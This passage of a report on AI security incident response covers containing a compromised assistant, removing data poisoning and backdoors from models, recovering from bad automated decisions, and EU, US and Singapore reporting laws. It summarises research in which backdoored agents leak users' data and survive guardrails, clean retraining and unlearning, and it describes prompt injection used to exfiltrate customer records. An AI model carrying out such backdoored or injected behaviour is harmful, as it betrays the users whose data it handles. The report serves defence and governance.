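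A shutdown can be expensive. Suppose the retailer's assistant drafts 10,000 replies a week and saves staff five minutes on each. Without it, they would need another 833 hours a week, the work of about 22 full-time employees. If the retailer has already moved those people to other jobs, its managers may hesitate to shut the assistant down while the leak continues. The problem is worse for services that have to run all the time. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical electricity grid operator that relies on a vendor's AI assistant, and warns that unclear responsibility between vendor and operator could delay the response.

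A partial shutdown is less disruptive than a full one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) matches the containment method to the system's design. An operator can disable an agent's tools, reset a model's memory or quarantine a source of documents. The retailer could stop its assistant from sending email and opening customer records, but still let it draft replies from text that staff paste in. This only works if the assistant's builder provided a separate control for each function. Resetting the memory could destroy evidence of the attack, so the Coalition advises organisations to make forensic copies first.

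Some controls are available only to the model's provider. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that an operator can disable its own application, while the provider can isolate the servers that run the model, stop fine-tuning or restore an earlier version. If the fault is in the laboratory's model, the retailer can disconnect from it but can't repair it. The laboratory may also be reluctant to restore an old version because doing so would disrupt thousands of other customers.

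Switching off the assistant doesn't cancel its access tokens, which a thief could keep using, as in the Salesloft Drift breach. The retailer has to revoke them, along with any refresh tokens, in every connected service. If 50 employees have each connected the assistant to six systems, there could be 300 permissions to revoke. Some services accept an access token until it expires, even after an administrator has cancelled the connection. The retailer also has to look for anything the thief set up while inside, such as a new account or a rule that forwards email.

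### Removing poison from a model

If the attack came in an email, the retailer can delete the email and any false memories the assistant stored. But the model hasn't changed, so it is as vulnerable as before. Poisoned training data is harder to remove because it changes the model's weights. A team can usually delete a malicious program and reinstall the software from a clean copy, but a backdoor is spread across weights that the model also uses for legitimate work.

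| Method | What it changes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Text or images going into or out of the model | The entire backdoor, because the weights stay the same |
| Return to an earlier version | All the weights | Poison that entered before that version, and flaws fixed since |
| Retraining without the poisoned data | All the weights | The effects of poisoned records that nobody found |
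| Machine unlearning | Some or all of the weights | Behaviour that the model hides but hasn't lost |

A filter is the quickest option and can work well if the retailer knows which trigger to block, but it is much less reliable against an unknown trigger. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents leak users' information. The attack worked 100% of the time on a test of customer service tasks, and adding either of two guardrail models made no difference. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a cruder defence on a robot-control model, blurring the camera images to obscure the trigger. This reduced the attack's success rate only from 86.4% to 72.6%.

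Developers may also try training the compromised model further on clean data, which is cheaper than starting again. Boisvert and colleagues found that after training on thousands of clean examples, their backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time on customer service tasks and 100% on web tasks. They also tried rewarding one agent for completing ordinary tasks. Its success rate on those tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent was never penalised for responding to it.

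Some backdoors are easier to remove than others. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), training on clean data cut the success rate of a simple backdoor to zero in one small model and below 5% in another, but backdoors designed to persist survived. A developer who shows that a method removes a simple test backdoor therefore has little evidence that it would remove one made by a skilled attacker.

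Retraining from a clean starting point would solve the problem if the retailer could find every poisoned record. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulating 1% of the training data caused harm that persisted even after the researchers removed 80% of the manipulated records and retrained the model. In an image-recognition experiment in *Data Duplication* (2025), a backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time after the researchers deleted the poisoned images and retrained from scratch, because duplicates remained in the data.

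Automated screening may not find enough poisoned records to disable a backdoor. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the strictest of four detectors caught 20.8% of 200 poisoned records, leaving 158, and wrongly flagged about half of the clean records. In a related test, 100 poisoned records were enough to make the backdoor work 97.1% of the time.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data without the cost of full retraining. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term only when they can name the data and compare the result with a model that never saw it. Call all the training data D and the part to remove F. The comparison model learns from D∖F, which means everything in D except F. Unlearning succeeds approximately if

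Dist(unlearned model, model retrained on D∖F) ≤ τ

Dist measures how much the two models' weights or behaviour differ, and τ is the largest difference the developer will accept. Training is partly random, so the full definition compares the range of models that each procedure could produce.

A developer can't make the comparison in this definition directly without doing the retraining it hoped to avoid. Many tests instead check whether the model still gives the unwanted answer. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that still has the information can pass such a test by refusing to answer. Some methods simply train the model to make the unwanted answer less likely.

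The hidden information can return. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), further training on a small part of the removed data can restore the rest, and one 2024 study recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge. Even quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, can bring some of it back. The 88% figure may overstate the difficulty for the retailer, because it mostly reflects facts learned in pretraining, and information added by fine-tuning seems easier to remove.

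The evidence on whether unlearning can remove the effects of poisoned data is also mixed. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concluded that current methods were not "ready for prime time" and offered little benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that most of the methods it tested neutralised a backdoor in an image classifier, though five did not. Its tests assumed that the developer had already identified the poisoned data, which is often the hardest part. One method tested in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. These results suggest that unlearning can work, but a developer can't assume it will work on a new attack.

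A more promising method doesn't require the defender to know the attacker's trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a compromised agent a second backdoor with their own trigger. They then trained the agent to behave normally when that trigger appeared, hoping it would also stop responding to the attacker's.

In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, defenders erased about 56% of the original backdoors by adding a second one. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but set off the defenders' action instead. Further training removed most of the remaining backdoors. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the agent was trained to complete the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when it was trained to acknowledge the trigger and refuse.

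These results are much better than those Boisvert and colleagues got from clean training alone, perhaps because the second step teaches the agent how to respond to a trigger. But the experiments used one fairly small model with backdoors planted during fine-tuning, and traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal calculations. The researchers could also check their results with the original trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know.

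### Recovering from 24 days of bad decisions

Getting the system running again is only part of recovery. The retailer can't get the fifty addresses back, just as it couldn't get back a stolen spreadsheet. It can warn the customers and delete any copies in its own logs, the assistant's memory and its fine-tuned models. If a model has been making decisions, the retailer also has to find the bad ones and try to reverse them.

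In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a retailer uses a model to approve or refuse refunds, and fine-tunes it every week by training the previous version on new records. On day 0, poisoned records enter the weekly run, and the resulting model goes into use immediately. Staff discover the poison on day 24. At 600 decisions a day, the model has by then made 24 × 600 = 14,400 decisions that need review. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 1,200 hours.

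The runs on days 7, 14 and 21 each started from weights that already contained the poison, so the last clean version is from day −7, a week before the poisoned run. Restoring it means repeating four weekly runs with clean data. The day 14 version still contains the poison, though restoring it would lose only one weekly update. If the retailer restores that version, resumes the weekly runs and takes ten more days to notice the mistake, the model will have made another 6,000 suspect decisions.

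The retailer might also be unable to tell which run used the poisoned data. To be safe, it could return to its oldest saved version, from day −35, and treat every later version as suspect. It would then have to repeat eight weekly runs and review every decision made since day −28, when the next version went into use.

| Version restored | Situation | Weekly runs to repeat | Decisions to review | Review time |
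|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day −7 | The retailer knows when the poison entered | 4 | 14,400 | 1,200 hours |
| Day 14 | The retailer chooses a poisoned version and notices ten days later | 5 | 20,400 | 1,700 hours |
| Day −35 | The retailer doesn't know when the poison entered | 8 | 31,200 | 2,600 hours |

The extra review in the day −35 case comes from missing records, not from the choice of an older version itself. But an older version lacks later updates and security improvements, so the retailer has to test it before relying on it again.

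Deleting the original poisoned records may not clean the data for the repeated runs, because some of the 12,600 decisions the poisoned model made by day 21 may also have become training examples.

Good records could make the review much shorter. The retailer could run all 14,400 claims through the older, clean model and send staff only those where its decision differs from the original one. If the models disagreed on 3% of claims, staff would have 432 to check, which would take 36 hours. This requires the full text of each claim, which the retailer may have deleted for privacy reasons. The comparison could also miss a few bad decisions, because the older model makes mistakes too. The retailer can still pay customers it wrongly refused, but it may never recover money it paid to fraudsters.

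### What the response frameworks ask for

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, organises its advice around the usual stages of incident response. Before an incident, an organisation should list its models and data, record system prompts and tool calls, practise its response and decide who can take a model offline. In the coalition's example, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take the model offline, an AI engineer carries it out and the legal team advises. After containing the incident, the organisation should find the root cause, clean the data, replace keys and tokens, and restore or retrain the model. It should then test the repaired system, bring it back in stages and review the response within one or two weeks.

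The retailer could do most of this for its own refund model. For the rented model behind its email assistant, it would need the laboratory's training data to look for poison and older versions of the model to undo the damage. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants contracts to set out each company's responsibilities during an incident. In its sample playbook for data poisoning, software scans the training data for anomalies and a person reviews the results, but the playbook includes no steps for repairing the model. The sample playbooks for prompt injection and false memories are more useful because they include steps such as quarantining a session or deleting the affected memory.

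Japan AISI focuses on observability, the ability to see what an AI system is doing and why, and controllability, the ability to stop the smallest faulty part while the rest keeps working. An organisation that can stop its system but can't see the cause of a fault is likely to shut down too much. Japan AISI's January 2026 guide recommends keeping a history of the models, data and outside services in each system, so that responders can trace a fault and isolate it.

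Much of that history has to come from suppliers. In one of Japan AISI's hypothetical cases, a hidden instruction in a report makes a company's AI agent ship goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer replies that "the model is normal", the service provider says the command was unexpected, and the customer never learns the cause. In another case, a provider fine-tunes a model on wrongly labelled data but doesn't have the training logs that would show where the labels came from. With complete logs, responders could find the bad data and restore the model to a safe state.

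The guide presents a concept and leaves detailed procedures to later documents. Its most ambitious proposal is to have another AI system identify the cause of an incident and choose what to shut down. This could save time, but an attacker might target that system too. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI tools used to investigate incidents face the same danger, and suggests running them in isolated environments.

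### How much of this needs a new response plan?

Gekker and colleagues argue that existing incident response frameworks don't fit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They say these frameworks mostly don't cover stolen models, attacks on a model's integrity, manipulated inputs or misaligned behaviour. Their July 2026 study recommends separate playbooks for developers, operators and regulators, tested through exercises before organisations adopt them widely.

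More than 20 experts contributed to the study's rankings. The researchers interviewed five people, asked 14 workshop participants to score the importance of possible projects, and had seven other experts estimate the effort involved. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A project therefore scores well if it is important, fairly easy and not already crowded. Incident response came third for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared library of security resources and specifications for high-level attack testing. It didn't make the top ten for importance, where a national strategy to deter attacks on AI came first and sharing information about incidents came second.

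The ranking is a rough guide. The researchers converted the experts' marks so that the top mark counted as 100 and the next as only 10. With 14 people scoring, a single top mark would add about seven points to a project's average, and incident response averaged 11.5. The experts voted only on which projects deserved priority, not on the claim that existing response models don't fit, which came from the specialists who wrote that part of the study.

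Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessments to AI companies and governments, and two of them co-founded it and hold shares. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. In the study, the researchers disclose that their recommendations could expand both companies' markets, and say that independent reviewers looked for bias. They don't list incident response among the recommendations that match the companies' products, so the conflict is weaker here than for their advice on attack testing and auditing.

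The opposing view is that standard response practice already covers most cases. Gekker and colleagues concede that it fits data leaks and privacy breaches. Japan AISI says its approach extends existing frameworks without replacing them, and the Coalition for Secure AI leaves ordinary incident response to established guidance such as NIST's. Real attacks also support this view. After the Drift and LiteLLM breaches, the urgent work was to revoke stolen credentials and check what the attackers had accessed, which competent response teams already know how to do.

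That is a good argument against writing a separate plan for AI, especially as confirmed poisoning attacks are rare. It is less convincing for the refund model, because standard practice assumes that a team can recognise a clean copy and restore it. The retailer could keep its existing plan for stolen tokens and leaked addresses, and add saved model versions, a record of the data each was trained on, and an agreement with suppliers on which logs they will keep and share.

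## What do current laws and standards require?

Standards call for much of what would help the retailer recover, such as a recovery plan and records of training data, but they are voluntary. AI-specific laws are binding, but they mainly cover developers of the most powerful models and companies that supply or use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and lending. Using an email assistant doesn't put the retailer in either group. If the retailer were in the EU, its main legal duties after the leak of fifty addresses would come from data protection law, which applies whether or not a leak involves AI.

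### From government advice to a European standard

In November 2023, the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partner agencies from other countries. The guidelines are voluntary and cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. In January 2025, after a consultation in 2024, the UK government published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which is also voluntary. The last of its 13 principles covers the disposal of data and models at the end of a system's life.

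ETSI published a technical specification based on this work in April 2025. It then consulted national standards bodies in more than 30 countries and adopted the text as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI lifecycle. The standard groups 13 principles into five lifecycle stages. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

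The standard still isn't law. ETSI can't fine a company for ignoring it, and it becomes binding only when a contract or a law refers to it. For example, the retailer could require compliance in its contract with the assistant's builder, and sue if the builder didn't comply. ETSI also has a specification for checking compliance, so a customer can ask for test results as well as a promise to comply.

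In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company that claims to comply has to meet every applicable "shall" but can depart from a "should". ETSI divides the duties that matter most after an incident as follows:

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Incident plans | Developers and operators create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system | They help users during and after an incident, on terms agreed in contracts |
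| Recovery | Operators adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI | Operators make sure they can restore a known good state |
| Updates | Developers provide security updates "where possible", and have contingency plans for when they can't | Developers retest after a major update as if it were a new model |
| Monitoring | Operators log system and user actions | Operators analyse the logs, and both groups track performance over time |
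| Public training data | Developers document where the data came from and how they used it | The record includes at least the source, such as a web address, and the date of collection |

The retailer could therefore comply even if nobody reads its logs and its recovery plan doesn't guarantee a clean model to restore. Complying in this way would do little to help with the poisoned refund model.

Other requirements are stronger. Developers and operators must limit an AI system's permissions to what it needs to function, which would rule out giving the assistant access to every customer record. Developers must also tell operators about threats they can't resolve, such as prompt injection, and operators must tell users. Both groups must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the retailer couldn't rely entirely on the laboratory's tests.

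### Security duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts take effect at different times. Its most detailed security rules cover high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. One consists of systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The other consists of AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

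The Annex III list includes lending. According to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the leasing industry's trade body Leaseurope, this covers AI that judges people's creditworthiness but not AI that detects financial fraud. The retailer's email assistant and its detector for false refund claims are therefore probably both outside the high-risk rules.

Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk systems with an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain that level throughout the lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality among the attacks that providers should guard against. The Article doesn't name prompt injection, but it requires resilience against attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, a description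 that fits prompt injection well. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become part of later training data.

The Article contains no numerical threshold, so a provider has to show that its protection is appropriate. A harmonised standard would make this easier. Once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The intended cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. It was out for public consultation until 30 July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). ETSI says its own standard can support compliance with the Act, but following it doesn't create the same legal presumption.

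The EU postponed the rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, partly because the standards were delayed. In June, the European Parliament and the Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July. It moved the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so Article 15 is not yet binding in December 2026.

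Even after those dates, the rules will apply to a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold. A company that sells its first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

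Once Article 15 applies, a provider that breaches it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the omnibus extends this lower limit to slightly larger companies.

The Act will also require some of the supplier agreements that the retailer currently has to negotiate for itself. From the same dates, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The requirement covers suppliers of models and tools, and exempts most free and open-source components but not open-weight general-purpose models. The omnibus adds fines for failing to make such an agreement.

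### Duties on the most powerful models

The laboratory that trained the retailer's model may already have binding duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The article covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, including protecting the weights from theft. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

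These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, but developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The phrase "without undue delay" sets no exact deadline. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a more specific way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers that haven't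 signed can show compliance in other ways.

Fine-tuning a model on old correspondence wouldn't normally bring the retailer under these rules. In its guidelines, the Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role, which now includes supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a laboratory's chatbot. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep data. To enforce these orders, it can impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those that financial institutions provide in connection with their regulated services.

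### What counts as a serious AI incident?

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. Whether an incident is serious depends on the harm it leads to, not on how the attack worked. The four kinds of harm are:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
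- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone dies, and two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first if it needs more time to investigate.

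An operator that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the operator takes on the provider's reporting duties.

EU fundamental rights law protects personal data, so a leak could count as serious under the third kind of harm. But the Commission proposes to limit this category to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. Most of its examples concern discrimination, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. A leak of fifty addresses would probably not qualify, even from a high-risk system.

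The rules on investigation could also slow containment. Before notifying the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and might affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates, changes to settings and modified logs, all normal steps in an emergency. A team that wants to restore an older model should therefore notify the authorities first.

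Article 73's start date is less clear. The omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* includes no separate delay for that chapter, so read literally, the reporting duty began on 2 August 2026. But the duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed sections. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, therefore gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for reporting too. This reading is more sensible, since a provider can't easily comply before the rules classifying its system apply.

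The possible penalty for a late report depends on who supervises the system. Article 73 isn't on the Act's list of duties that carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so each EU country sets its own penalty. The omnibus lets the AI Office apply that maximum to any breach by a company it supervises.

### Products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's other main law on software security, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its main duties fall on manufacturers. It generally doesn't cover software that customers use only as an online service, unless that service is part of a product. The Act could therefore cover an assistant that the retailer installs on its own servers, but might not cover a similar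 one on the builder's website.

Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification. Reports go through a shared platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The duty also covers products sold before it began.

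The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include prompt injection. The maker of an installed assistant might therefore have 24 hours to send a warning after learning that an attacker had used a malicious email against a customer.

Manufacturers must meet the rest of the Act from 11 December 2027. They will have to sell products with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, then provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The rule on default settings could have prevented some of the problems that scans found in 2026, such as AI servers that needed no password.

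A manufacturer that breaks these rules could face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines also apply only from 11 December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty began. Small companies won't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Organisations that support open-source software without selling it have lighter duties and are exempt from all fines.

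Some products fall under both this law and the AI Act. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers install it on their own computers. The software is a product with digital elements, and recruitment is a high-risk use of AI. It will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it passes three tests:

1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
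2. The company's process for handling vulnerabilities meets them too.
3. The product's declaration of conformity, in which the company certifies that it complies, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the omnibus repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule saves the company from proving the same thing twice. But under the third test, the company can't ignore attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. It also still has to meet the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness. The timing is slightly awkward, because the high-risk rules for recruitment begin nine days before the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act.

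### Which deadlines would apply to a leak at a bank?

Three older kinds of EU law require organisations to report incidents whether or not AI is involved:

- **The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data. Failing to report a breach can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
- **The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025. It sets no maximum fine for banks, so penalties depend on national law.
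- **The NIS2 Directive** covers important organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, through national laws. Those laws must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most essential organisations.

In a hypothetical case set in December 2026, an EU bank has bought a customer service assistant from a software firm and runs it on its own servers. The assistant answers questions about accounts by sending requests to a model at an outside laboratory. It is not used for lending decisions. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the assistant send the account details of 2,000 customers to an outside address.

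The bank confirms the leak at 09:00 on Monday and tells the software firm at noon. At 13:00, it classifies the leak as a "major" incident under DORA, based on factors such as the services affected, the number of customers and the data lost. The European Commission set DORA's time limits in a separate technical standard.

| Duty | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
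| DORA, initial notification | The bank classifies the incident as major | 17:00 Monday (four hours) | Financial supervisor | Yes |
| DORA, intermediate report | The bank sends the initial notification | 17:00 Thursday, if it sent the first at 17:00 Monday | Financial supervisor | Yes |
| DORA, final report | The bank sends its latest intermediate report | One month | Financial supervisor | Yes |
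| GDPR, Article 33 | The bank becomes aware of the data breach | 09:00 Thursday (72 hours) | Data protection authority | Yes, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The bank becomes aware of a breach likely to pose a high risk to people | Without undue delay | Affected customers | Probably |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | The software firm learns that an attacker has exploited its product | Noon Tuesday, then noon Thursday, then 14 days after a remedy is available | CSIRT and ENISA | Probably, but to the firm and not the bank |
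| NIS2, Article 23 | An organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the second report | CSIRT or national authority | No, because DORA's reporting rules replace it for banks |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days at most | Market surveillance authority | No, because the assistant isn't high-risk and the high-risk rules haven't started |
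| AI Act, Article 55 | The laboratory learns of a serious incident involving its model | Without undue delay | AI Office | Probably not, because the harm is limited |

The bank therefore has to send its first report within eight hours of confirming the leak, probably before anyone knows exactly how the attack worked. DORA and the GDPR let the bank add details later. Neither law's reporting duty depends on whether AI caused the leak, so the bank can meet its deadlines while investigators check whether the assistant was responsible.

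The bank can't gain much time by classifying the incident slowly. If it took until 08:00 on Tuesday, it would have only one hour left to report, because DORA also sets a limit of 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of the incident. If it discovers only after that limit that the incident is major, it has four hours from the new classification. These deadlines run from when the bank becomes aware of the incident or classifies it, not from the attack, so a bank that takes three months to notice a leak could still report it on time, though it might face penalties for poor security.

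The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. A bank should check the current text before writing the 72-hour limit into its procedures.

The table could change if the assistant also scored loan applicants after 2 December 2027. It could then be a high-risk system, and the bank might have to inform the system's provider within 24 hours. For credit-scoring systems covered by DORA's reporting rules, though, the European Commission would limit reports under Article 73 to infringements of fundamental rights. DORA also gives the bank a protection that the retailer lacks, because the bank's contracts must oblige technology suppliers to help with incidents involving their service, either free or at a price set in advance.

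### Federal and state rules in the United States

Much of the US guidance on AI security is voluntary. The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It helps an organisation choose priorities, but ignoring it carries no penalty. NIST has also been developing "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as agents. The overlays could matter more to federal agencies, which already have to use the catalogue. A private company would normally need to follow them only if a contract required it.

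Federal incident reporting rules mostly cover cybersecurity in general. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered organisations to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved the target for the final version to May 2026, so organisations should check the rule's status before relying on these deadlines. Under a separate rule adopted in 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

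California's SB 53, an AI-specific law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

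California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, or if another part of the definition applies. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer would report a serious theft of weights within five days, even if nobody had been hurt. A company that operates in both places might therefore have to report a theft promptly to the EU but not report it to California at all.

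New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will put similar duties on large developers. The governor signed it in December 2025, with agreed amendments to follow. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it happened. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state law would cover the retailer or the leak of customers' addresses, though ordinary state data breach laws might.

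In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposal that Congress could use to override those laws. The order couldn't cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act without an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so developers still have to prepare for a state law unless one of these displaces it.

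### Singapore's mix of guidance and law

Singapore also combines voluntary guidance on AI security with binding rules on personal data. Its Cyber Security Agency published *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024. Like ETSI's standard, the guidelines cover five stages, from planning and design to end of life. Companies face no penalty for not following them. ETSI has compared its requirements with Singapore's guidelines, which should help companies that want to follow both.

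Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires an organisation to report a breach that affects at least 500 people or is likely to cause significant harm. The organisation has three calendar days to report after it decides that the breach meets either test, so it has time to assess what happened first. The regulator can fine the organisation up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

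If the retailer's assistant sent fifty names and postal addresses to an attacker, the retailer would probably not have to report the leak under Singapore law, because too few people were affected and the law's list of especially harmful data focuses on details such as financial and medical records. It would probably have to report the same leak in the EU, because the GDPR has no minimum number of affected people.

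## Why is it hard to write and enforce a rule that works?

The laws that might require the retailer to report its leak specify little about how secure its assistant should have been. A rule that sets a security standard is hard to write and enforce for five reasons. No test can show that a model is secure, and attacks change faster than standards. Several companies control parts of each system, some of those companies are beyond the regulator's reach, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about failures. Each problem has a partial solution, but solving one can make another worse.

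### No test shows that a model is secure

Suppose a regulator required that prompt injections succeed no more than 5% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, would pass against a fixed set of attacks but fail badly against adaptive ones. The rule would therefore also have to specify the attacker, including how many attempts and how much computing power it gets. Publishing those details would tell developers what to train against, and a model could learn to resist the examiners' attacks without becoming much harder to fool with others. Examiners could keep the attacks secret, but then a company that failed would find it hard to check or challenge the result.

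A pass also applies only to the version the examiners tested. If a laboratory releases a new version every month and an auditor tests one a year, the other eleven reach customers without an outside test. Even a good result for the model would be weak evidence that the retailer's assistant is secure, because the assistant has its own tools and permissions.

ETSI's standard doesn't specify how well a system must withstand attacks. It requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain whatever controls they use. Developers must test a system before releasing it, but they can choose the tests, and the standard only recommends using independent testers. Operators can consider cost and their own risk tolerance when deciding which controls to apply. A company that tolerates a lot of risk could therefore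 comply with weaker controls than a cautious competitor.

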